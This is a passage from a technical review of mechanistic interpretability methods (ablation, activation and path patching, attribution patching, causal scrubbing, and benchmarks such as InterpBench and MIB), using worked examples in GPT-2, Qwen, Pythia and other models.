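Qwen3-4B normally solved 90% of a sample of 100 arithmetic word problems. When the researchers put zeros in layers 30 and above before the model began its answer, it solved 48%, compared with 88% when they used filler entries in those layers instead. With zeros in layers 27 and above, it solved 1%. Filler also did much less damage than zeros in the other models and on two sets of programming problems.

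The gap was also large when the researchers let the model write part of its answer first. With filler from layer 27 upwards, accuracy reached 87% if they waited for 25 tokens, but with zeros they had to wait for about 170. The median normal answer was 147 tokens long, so many answers were probably complete before the zeros went in, and the model may not have recovered at all.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need the prompt's form but not its content. In the published examples with zeros from layer 27 upwards, the output began sensibly, then repeated a single word, such as "dog", until it was cut off. This looks like a general breakdown rather than just the loss of the question. Both replacements remove the question from the upper layers, so most of the extra damage from zeros must have another cause.

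The conclusion about content needs some qualification. The layers below the cutoff could still read the original prompt, and according to the published pseudocode, the first token of each answer came from the unaltered run. The model also lost details when filler replaced the entries from layer 27 upwards. It treated a 30% discount as 10%, renamed Lily and Amy "Lia" and "Ava", and named a function `a` instead of using the requested name. The last error may have come from the filler, in which case the filler was not entirely neutral. The experiment also can't show which part of the form matters, such as the formatting, the length or the first few tokens.

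The cache has a much stronger influence when the replacement starts at a lower layer. In one example, the task was to sort points by distance using merge sort. After 15 tokens, the researchers replaced the cache from layer 12 upwards with entries from a prompt about sorting email addresses using bubble sort. The model wrote a function with the requested name, but it contained a bubble sort that compared email domains. A cached prompt can thus determine most of what a model writes next, so masking a head only in the continuation may leave much of the head's influence in place.

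### Scoring each position separately

An experiment that reports one score per component can hide these problems, because the score doesn't show which positions contributed to it. Many automatic methods for finding circuits have the same limitation because they estimate how much each connection between two components matters at each token, then add the estimates.

Haklay and colleagues identify two errors that result from adding a connection's scores across positions. If a connection raises the right answer's lead by 1.0 at one position and lowers it by 0.9 at another, its total is only 0.1, so it looks unimportant. A connection that scores 0.1 at each of 15 positions totals 1.5, so it outranks one that scores 1.0 at a single crucial position.

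To measure the first error in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, they ranked the connections with and without cancellation between positions. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made with the same method from different samples of prompts. For the second error, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their own method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores the connections between positions, by estimating what would happen if a head's query, key or value came from the other prompt. The basic estimate for a connection is

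(sender's output on the second prompt − its output on the first) · gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the result responds to a small change in the receiving component's input. In a shared prefix the two outputs are the same, so the first factor, their difference, is zero and the estimate is exactly zero.

Haklay and colleagues tested PEAP on the year task with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", each paired with a second prompt whose starting year ends in "01". The circuits PEAP found were about as faithful as those from the older method but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

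The shared prefix probably accounts for part of this saving. GPT-2 reads "1741" as "17" and "41", so the two prompts are identical up to and including the first "17". A circuit that ignores position must include each of its connections at all of these tokens, while a position-aware circuit can leave out the connections in the prefix. If the faithfulness test also takes its replacement activations from the second prompt, leaving out these connections doesn't affect the result, because the prefix activations are the same in both prompts. The smaller circuit may therefore explain well how the model uses "41" without fully explaining how it does the task.

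Scoring by position is harder when prompts vary in length, since the tenth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this by dividing prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. A language model can choose and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-designed labels, provided that the language model was also given the tokens that most influenced the model under study. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the researchers split the IOI prompts into two sets by which name came first.

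Garg and Beck use a simpler division in their study of corrupted inputs. They restore activations from an uncorrupted run either at the tokens that were changed or at all the others. The unchanged tokens include any that come before the first corruption, where restoring activations has no effect. Any effect of restoring activations at unchanged tokens must therefore come from later ones, whose activations in the corrupted run contain information from the changed tokens.

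### Text that tokenises differently once joined

A shared prefix consists of matching tokens, not characters, so its length depends on the model. Llama 3 splits a four-digit year after the third digit, so "1741" becomes "174" and "1", and "1701" becomes "170" and "1". The shared prefix therefore ends before the year in Llama 3, but includes the year's first two digits in GPT-2.

Joining two pieces of text can also change the tokens at the boundary. GPT-2's tokenizer usually combines a space with the word after it. If a prefix ends in "drink to" followed by a space, that space is a separate token when the prefix is tokenised alone, but part of the name's token when "Mary" is included. A researcher who caches the prefix and then adds "Mary" gives the model a different token sequence from the one produced by tokenising the whole sentence. The extra token also moves everything after it by one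 position, which can misalign the two runs in a patching experiment.

In the ablation study of copying and addition, Huang guarded against this by tokenising each question both alone and with its answer. If the question's tokens were not an exact prefix of the joined text's tokens, Huang's program discarded the example and generated another. Garg and Beck compare each pair token by token and exclude pairs that differ in length. For cached prefixes, it is safest to tokenise the complete texts first and cache only the tokens they all share.

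## Ablation compared with patching and transfer tests

Ablation shows what a model loses without a component. Activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, can also show what the component's normal output restores. These two results can differ sharply for the same attention head, and neither shows that the head would have the same effect on a different prompt.

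### Patching in two directions

Patching requires a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior under study, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in". A researcher can patch between them in two directions:

- **Noising** copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If "Rome" loses its lead, the clean activation was necessary for the answer.
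- **Denoising** copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If "Rome" takes the lead, the clean activation was sufficient to restore the answer.

Noising is resample ablation with a closely matched replacement text. Denoising has no counterpart among the usual ablations, which all start from a normal run and remove something from it.

Suppose an answer depends on two heads, A and B. In one model either head alone is enough to produce the right answer, and in another model both are needed.

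| Head A | Head B | Answer if either head is enough | Answer if both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | right | right |
| corrupted | clean | right | wrong |
| clean | corrupted | right | wrong |
| corrupted | corrupted | wrong | wrong |

Noising starts in the top row and corrupts one head, while denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one head. Both end in the middle rows, so they differ only in where they start.

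If either head is enough, the middle rows have the same answer as the top row, so noising finds neither head and denoising finds both. If both are needed, the middle rows match the bottom row, so noising finds both and denoising finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda give backup heads as an example of redundancy, and a later head that depends on an earlier one as an example of the case where both are needed. The directions are easy to confuse. For example, a figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) pairs noising with the redundant case.

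The same comparison works for partial effects. Write f(*a*, *b*) for the logit difference, with 1 for a clean head and 0 for a corrupted one:

noising effect of A = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)

denoising effect of A = f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

If the logit difference is 3.0 when heads A and B are both clean, 2.5 when only one is clean and 0 when both are corrupted, then corrupting A alone (noising) lowers it by 0.5, while restoring A alone (denoising) raises it by 2.5. The two effects are equal only if A's effect is the same whether B is clean or corrupted. A much larger effect from denoising suggests that another component can substitute for A, and a much larger effect from noising suggests that A relies on another component.

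Denoising can also miss the components that produce an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination by raising "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

Noising shows that the model needs both the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace". The neuron's clean activation already reflects both words, so copying it restores the answer without the head. A late component can therefore be sufficient because it receives the results of earlier computation, even if it adds little itself.

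### Corruption methods and metrics

The way a researcher corrupts the prompt can change which components seem to matter. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods. One replaces the key words with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds strong random noise to the key words' embeddings, which are the vectors the residual stream starts with.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise to argue that models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring the clean outputs of several neighboring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced words instead. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored.

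The case for locating facts in particular layers is weaker if it depends on one way of corrupting the prompt. The peak may still be real, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it is an artefact. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, word replacement gave the more concentrated result.

The two methods also found different heads in Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments on the repeated name. For each type of head, the table shows how many each method detected out of the total counted, using the probability of the correct name as the metric.

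| Type of head | Name replaced | Noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Duplicate-token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

When noise was added to the embeddings, head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that normally helps, seemed to harm the model's performance. Zhang and Nanda found that the head then mostly stops attending to the first "John", probably because a head in layer 0 reads the noisy embeddings directly. They suspect that noise puts the model in an unfamiliar state, an objection others also raise against zero ablation.

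The choice of metric also affects which heads patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the name and measured the logit difference instead of the probability, they detected both negative name movers instead of one. Probability can hide a negative component because it can't fall far when it is already near zero. Suppose only two names compete and the right one trails by 3 logits in the corrupted run, so its probability is 4.7%. Restoring a head that adds 1 to the logit difference raises the probability by 7.2 points, to 11.9%. Restoring a head that subtracts 1 lowers it by only 2.9 points, to 1.8%. Measured by logit difference, the two effects are the same size.

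### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads its output. Path patching limits the change to one connection, from a sender to a receiver. The noising version has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the outputs of all components.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output, hold the components between the sender and the receiver at their clean outputs, and record what the receiver computes.
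3. Run the clean prompt again with this output in place of the receiver's normal one, let all later components respond, and measure the change in the answer.

If the receiver is the final step that computes the logits, all components after the sender stay fixed. Path patching then measures the sender's direct effect, which equals DLA(*c̃*) − DLA(*c*) apart from any change in the normalisation divisor. If the receiver is another component, path patching can also measure contributions that DLA assigns to later heads. Wang and colleagues used this to trace the IOI circuit back from the name movers to heads that write at earlier positions.

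Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for distinguishing a component that passes a signal on from one that adjusts it. For example, suppose head B reads the output of head A, and patching A changes the logit difference by 0.6. At least three arrangements could produce this total:

| Role of B | Effect of A on the answer directly | Effect of A through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on A's signal | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
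| Amplifies A's signal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Opposes A's signal | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Ordinary patching of A cannot distinguish these arrangements, but patching each path separately can.

The choice between denoising and noising still matters when researchers patch paths. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back the answer. The head then sends the right signal to the neuron without further intervention. When noising, the researcher corrupts everything else and must leave three connections clean, including the one from the head to the neuron. Denoising can therefore identify a sufficient set of connections that omits part of the circuit.

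### Testing a whole explanation

A circuit's faithfulness shows whether its components are enough to preserve the behavior, but not whether the researcher has correctly described what each one does. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the description. The researcher states which feature of the prompt each component's output depends on, and the test replaces that output with the same component's output on a randomly chosen prompt that has the same value of the feature. If the description says a component is irrelevant, the replacement can come from any prompt. If the description is right, the replacements preserve everything the model uses, so its performance should stay about the same.

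For instance, a researcher might claim that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position where the repeated name first occurred. In the sentence about Mary and John, the repeated name, "John", comes second. To test the claim, the researcher would replace these heads' outputs with their outputs from sentences with other names, where the repeated name also comes second. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, the heads must also carry other information, such as the name itself.

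A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the metric is an average, replacements that help on some prompts can offset replacements that hurt on others. A vague explanation also passes more easily, because if it claims that an output depends on many features, few other prompts can supply a replacement. An explanation can even pass when it omits one of two redundant heads, since the other head is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers who test a circuit this way usually don't claim to have found the smallest one.

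### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately becomes expensive in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one requires its own run. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that networks also use in training to find how each internal value affects the result. For a component that outputs *c* on the clean prompt and *c̃* on the corrupted one,

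estimated effect = (*c̃* − *c*) · *g*

where *g* is the gradient of the metric at *c* in the clean run. PEAP applies the same idea to single connections. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from *c* to *c̃*.

The formula is closely related to DLA. If the metric is a token's logit and the researcher holds all later components and the divisor fixed, the gradient is *u* / *s*. The estimate is then *u* · (*c̃* − *c*) / *s*, which is exactly the direct effect. When later components can respond, attribution patching also includes a linear estimate of their responses.

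Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of components whose effects this method seriously underestimates. In one, the gradient is misleading because an attention weight is already close to its maximum. Suppose a head attends only to "Mary" and "John", and its attention score for "Mary" is higher by 6. The softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of 99.8%. If patching the head's query moves the score for "Mary" to 2 below the score for "John", the weight on "Mary" falls to 11.9%, a drop of 88 percentage points. The gradient predicts a drop of only 2 points, because the softmax curve is nearly flat at a difference of 6.

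The improved method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only to estimate how those weights affect the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two additional runs. On one pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, this change accounted for most of the improvement in attention components.

Attribution patching can also underestimate a component's total effect when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as they do under erasure. For example, a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95 give a total of 0.05. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

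To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and one of them produces the entire indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.0025. The final score is 1.025 / 11, or about 0.09. This is higher than the true total, but it keeps the component from disappearing from the ranking.

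Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose rankings this step corrected most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effect, as we would expect if direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so its correction must have another explanation, perhaps cancellation between indirect paths.

Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by the estimates, then checking the highest-ranked ones with real patching. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be. These checks measure errors relative to noising, so they don't correct for the redundant heads that noising misses.

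### Dormant pathways

Researchers can also patch part of an activation, such as its component along one direction, to test whether that direction carries particular information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can change the model's answer through a pathway that has no effect in normal runs.

Suppose a component writes two numbers. The first is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on every prompt, although later components would raise the logit of "Mary" if it were positive. The component therefore writes (1, 0) for "Mary" and (−1, 0) for "John", and this difference does not affect the model's answer.

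Now a researcher patches only the direction (1, 1) from a "Mary" prompt into a "John" prompt. The part of (1, 0) along this direction is (0.5, 0.5), and the part of (−1, 0) is (−0.5, −0.5). Swapping them gives

(−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model raises the logit for "Mary". The researcher might conclude that the direction normally carries the answer, but the patch activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Patching the component's whole output would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. So if patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole output doesn't, the direction may not normally carry the answer.

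In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s 'Interpretability Illusion' Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also reject some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions reported in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The toy example is valid on either view because it depends only on arithmetic. The dispute is about how to recognise such cases in real models, and an effect from patching one direction can't settle that by itself.

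### Moving a computation to another prompt

A stricter test asks whether a head's output has its supposed meaning in a new context. If the output represents "add these numbers", moving it into a subtraction question should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied this test to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The questions covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. Quirke distinguished four findings about a head:

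- **Necessity:** setting the head to zero lowers the log-probability of the right answer more on one type of question than on the others.
- **Readability:** a simple classifier can identify the type of question or operation from the head's output.
- **Repair:** after the ablation, restoring the head's normal output at certain positions undoes much of the damage.
- **Transfer:** copying the head's output into a different question makes the model perform the original operation there.

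Clock-time questions in Qwen seemed a promising case because zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, enough to reduce a probability to about 15% of its normal value. The largest drop on any other type of question was 0.486. The most important of the five heads, L0H0, matters mainly while the model reads the question. After ablating it, Quirke repaired 82% of the damage by restoring its output in the second half of the prompt, but 6% by restoring it at the answer positions.

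Quirke then took the head's output on a question that required adding hours and copied it into a matched question that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the answer to the addition question rose by 1.209. In a control where both questions required the same operation, the log-probability of the answer to the question the output came from rose by 1.338, so the first increase alone doesn't show that the head transferred addition. Answers in impossible or wrong formats also became more likely. The copied output carried broad information about the other question, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

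This result is less surprising because the head is in layer 0, where it reads only the embeddings of individual tokens, which no other component has processed yet. It might copy a word that indicates the operation, but it can't receive an operation that the model has already computed from the whole question.

Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads with strong repair at prompt positions, and none passed the transfer test. For five, the answer's log-probability changed by between −0.21 and +0.001. For the other three, the controls had a similar effect to the transfer. However, only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type received the full test with matched controls, and each type had 25 questions.

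The heads may still carry information about the operation even though these transfers failed. Transfer resembles denoising, because it tests whether one component's output is enough to produce a different answer. The subtraction question still contains its own instruction, which other heads continue to read. If the model determines the operation from several heads together, moving one of them would fail even if it carried part of the instruction. Ablating that head would still harm the answer, the operation could still be decoded from its output, and restoring that output would still repair the damage. Quirke also transferred some sets of five heads, but acknowledges that the state could be spread over other groups of heads or MLP layers.

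The test's own controls point to the same limit. Quirke added a vector known to represent a task into Qwen's residual stream. This raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 on prompts that left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero on prompts that specified an opposing task. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, the method could override the stated operation in one of three training runs, succeeding at a rate of 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. The other two runs didn't form a compact representation that the method could move.

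Quirke therefore gives strong evidence that necessity, readability and repair together don't guarantee transfer, but much weaker evidence that no transferable state exists. Even necessity can depend on the metric. Head L23H12 in Qwen seemed specific to arithmetic when Quirke measured log-probabilities. But when Quirke counted how often ablating the head made a correct answer wrong, the rate was 9.2% on arithmetic and 10.0% on the most affected other question type. Restoring the head at the answer positions repaired all the damage, so the head probably supports the chosen answer, whatever the type of question.

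### Comparing attribution, ablation and patching

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* applies all three methods to sets of heads in Pythia-410M. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. The model must then choose between "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The count effect is the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

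They intervened only at the last position of the prompt and gave each set of heads three scores:

- **Attribution** is the difference between the heads' summed DLA at the two counts, without the normalisation divisor.
- **Removal** is the share of the count effect that disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero.
- **Recovery** measures how closely the researchers can reproduce the count effect by giving the heads their average outputs from prompts with the other count. They patch in both directions and average the results.

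If later components didn't respond and the divisor didn't change, both methods would give the same size for the heads' contribution. Suppose the heads add 1.5 to the logit difference at the high count and 0.5 at the low count. Zeroing them would reduce the count effect by 1.0, and patching them would change each logit difference by 1.0. A constant preference for one word would cancel in both cases.

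Attribution predicted the result of ablation better than the result of patching. Across 500 sets of heads for each arrangement of the symbols, its correlation was between 0.84 and 0.92 with the ablation effect and between 0.76 and 0.88 with the patching effects.

The researchers also compared two ways of choosing heads. One takes the heads with the largest attribution scores. The other adds heads one by one, each time choosing the head that gives the whole set the best average of removal and recovery. The table lists removal and then recovery scores for sets of equal size, where 1 is the best possible score.

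| Order of the symbols | Number of heads | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by removal and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.920 / 0.960 | 0.906 / 0.974 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.704 / 0.648 | 0.655 / 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.934 / 0.831 | 0.916 / 0.914 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.895 / 0.716 | 0.866 / 0.823 |

In every row, ablating the heads chosen by attribution removed slightly more of the count effect than ablating the other set, but patching them recovered less of it. If a researcher used only one of these methods, their choice of set would depend on which one.

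The split is wider when the researchers select heads for only one goal. Averaged over the four arrangements, heads chosen only for removal had a removal score of 0.890 and a recovery score of 0.645. Heads chosen only for recovery had a removal score of 0.725 and a recovery score of 0.895. So a set of heads that removes an effect well is not necessarily the best set for reproducing it.

When the researchers patched heads individually and ranked them by how well each one recovered the effect in one direction, the resulting sets had a lower combined score than the attribution sets in all four arrangements. One possible reason is that the ranking used only one direction of patching, while the final score used both. A ranking of single heads also can't account for redundancy or for heads that are needed together. This may also contribute, although the attribution ranking has the same limitation.

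The comparison favors heads that DLA can detect. The search began by keeping the 192 heads with the largest attribution scores, half of all the heads in the model, so it could miss heads like the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit. Zeroing the selected heads at earlier positions, instead of at the last position, removed at most 5.9% of the count effect.

The differences in the table also need caution because three of the four arrangements have only one possible sequence for each count, so repeated runs can't show how the results would vary across prompts. For the random arrangement, a separate comparison with eight heads per set allowed an estimate of this variation. The average of removal and recovery was 0.039 higher for the set chosen by both scores than for the attribution set, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.015 to 0.065.

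The study also tested whether heads selected on symbolic prompts matter for ordinary language. The model received 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and had to determine whether more of them supported one state than its opposite. Its accuracy was 77.2%. Zeroing eight heads selected on symbolic prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and zeroing heads selected on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2 points.

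This is a weaker kind of transfer than the one Quirke tested. The researchers reused the list of heads but took new activations from the language prompts for the patching experiments. Both tasks also required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might compare amounts of evidence or only help to write the answer. To find out which, researchers could test the same heads on a version of the language task in which the model names the better-supported state.

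## Tests on models with known mechanisms and on benchmarks

When attribution and patching select different heads, as they did in Pythia-410M, the disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, because nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary model. Researchers therefore test methods on small models that contain a mechanism they chose, and use a shared benchmark to compare methods on ordinary models.

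### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A step that works on one position at a time becomes an MLP layer, and a step that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, and the compiled model has no normalisation.

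Their main example computes the share of characters so far that are "x", the same task that Miller and colleagues used to compare zero and resample ablation. On the input "xacx", an MLP layer writes 1, 0, 0 and 1 to a dimension that marks each "x". A head then averages these values and writes 0.5 to the output dimension at the last position.

In this model, DLA would give the head a score of 0.5 and the MLP layer a score of zero, because the MLP layer writes nothing to the output dimension. Zeroing either component would change the answer from 0.5 to 0. Ablation would therefore detect both steps of the program, while DLA would detect only the last one.

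Lindner and colleagues proposed testing interpretability methods on compiled models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that most of the weights in these models are zero and the variables never share directions in the residual stream. A method that works on such a model may therefore fail on an ordinary one.

### Training a circuit into a model

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow known programs. They assigned each program step to a component of the transformer and trained the model towards three goals:

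- **Correct answers:** the model gives the right output when nobody intervenes.
- **Matching swaps:** if a researcher replaces a step's result with its result on another input, in both the program and the transformer, the two outputs change in the same way.
- **No outside influence:** if a researcher swaps the output of a component that has no assigned step, the answer stays the same.

For example, the marks for "xacx" are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the marks for "aaca" are all 0. If a researcher inserts the second set of marks while the program runs on "xacx", its output falls from 0.5 to 0. The transformer must also output 0 when the researcher makes the same swap in the component that computes the marks. Without the third goal, which earlier training methods lacked, components outside the planned circuit still affected the output.

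The collection contains 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared methods on 16 of them. They scored each method's ranking of the connections between components by AUC, the chance that a connection in the planted circuit ranks above one outside it.

One method in the comparison, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), used real interventions. It works backwards from the output, replacing what each connection carries and removing the connection if the output hardly changes. The other methods used gradients, either to estimate the effect of each replacement or to train a mask.

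| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC has the higher AUC |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 91% |
| Learned mask over components | 74% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 56% |
| Learned mask over connections | 54% |

The percentages compare randomly chosen scores of the two methods and count ties as half. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the normal and replacement values, which helps when a single gradient is misleading. ACDC's advantage over the version with integrated gradients was not statistically significant, but 16 models are too few to show that the two methods are equally good.

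Ordinary attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the planned result, which isn't done with ordinary models.

### Zero ablation on planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues also ablated single components in different ways. Resample or mean ablation of a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of the answers in any of the 16 models. Zero ablation of some outside components had a measurable effect in eight of the models. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the answers.

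Zero ablation also missed a component that the model needed. In a model that detects spam, replacing the output of the circuit's component with its output on another input changed every answer, and mean ablation changed 22% of answers. Zeroing the component changed none, although zeroing one of the components outside the circuit changed 10%.

These results support the usual case against zero ablation, but the test favors resample ablation. The training allows components outside the planted circuit to add a value that doesn't depend on the input, and only zero ablation removes it. Gupta and colleagues also trained the models with swaps, so resample ablation was almost certain to agree with their labels. They acknowledge that the zero-ablation results may mean the planted circuits are not entirely the true ones.

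The model that only copies its input got 63% of its answers right when everything outside its labelled circuit was mean-ablated at once. The circuit is therefore not enough to do the task in that test, even though no component outside it seemed to matter on its own.

### Planted circuits without backups

The planted IOI circuit detects the repeated name, inhibits it and then copies the other name, in three successive steps. It has no backup heads or negative name movers. Swapping the median component of this circuit changed the answer on 99% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, swapping the median head of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found changed the answer on 1.4%. Part of the gap is because each step in the planted model occupies a whole layer, but Gupta and colleagues also suggest that GPT-2's circuit is more redundant.

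They discouraged redundancy even more in 69 models added later. During training, they swapped a random half of the outside components at the same time so that these components couldn't compensate for one another. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the behavior that causes some of the largest disagreements between DLA and ablation. A method can score well on these models and still miss the name movers in GPT-2. A fairer test would include models with a planted backup.

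### A benchmark on ordinary models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on models not designed to be interpretable. Its circuit-localisation track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and school science questions.

Each method gives every connection or component a score. The researchers build circuits of ten sizes from the highest scores, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. They replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a fixed second prompt and measure a logit difference, usually between the answers to the two prompts. The faithfulness of a circuit is

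*f* = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (whole model − fully ablated model)

where each term is a logit difference. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0, and one that matches the whole model scores 1.

Mueller and colleagues plot *f* against circuit size and calculate two scores from the curve:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
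- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1. Zero is best.

Suppose a circuit leaves out the negative name movers and reaches an *f* of 1.5. This raises its CPR, because the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does. But it also raises its CMD, because the circuit misses part of what the model does. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help with a task, and CMD to judging whether a circuit explains the model's whole behavior.

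Neither score measures performance on very small circuits well. Circuit size runs from 0 to 100% of the connections on a linear scale, so half of each score comes from circuits with more than half of the connections. A method could recover nothing with 2% of the connections and everything with 5%, and its CMD would be only about 0.035. Random circuits have a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

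The table gives results for two tasks, along with the AUC on a model with a planted IOI circuit.

| Method | AUC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CPR, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Qwen on colors | CPR, Qwen on colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching, paired prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
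| Attribution patching, optimal constant | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients from input to input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients within each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients from input to input performed best overall. Li and Janson's learned mask was competitive on CMD but needed too much memory for the larger models.

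Surprisingly, exact patching did very well on GPT-2 but worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of single replacements may not predict the effect of many together. Too few examples would normally push an AUC towards 0.5 rather than below it, so that alone probably doesn't explain the result on the planted circuit.

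DLA was not among the methods tested. The most similar method was information flow routes, which also uses the components' outputs without intervention. It is based on the assumption that a component matters to a later one if its output is similar to the later one's input. It was usually better than random, but on CMD it was worse than random in three of the eleven combinations of model and task.

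### Scoring circuits by ablation

The benchmark tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from the paired prompt, which could favor methods that use the same replacement to find the circuit. With attribution patching, using activations from the paired prompt gave a lower CMD than using mean activations in all eleven combinations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search then resembles the evaluation, but they also argue that paired prompts isolate the relevant difference more precisely.

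The order was reversed on the planted circuit, where the score depends on known connections. The paired prompt did slightly worse there than the mean and the optimal constant. The differences are small and come from a single model, but they give no sign that the paired prompt is better at finding true connections. Its lower CMD may therefore come largely from the match between search and evaluation.

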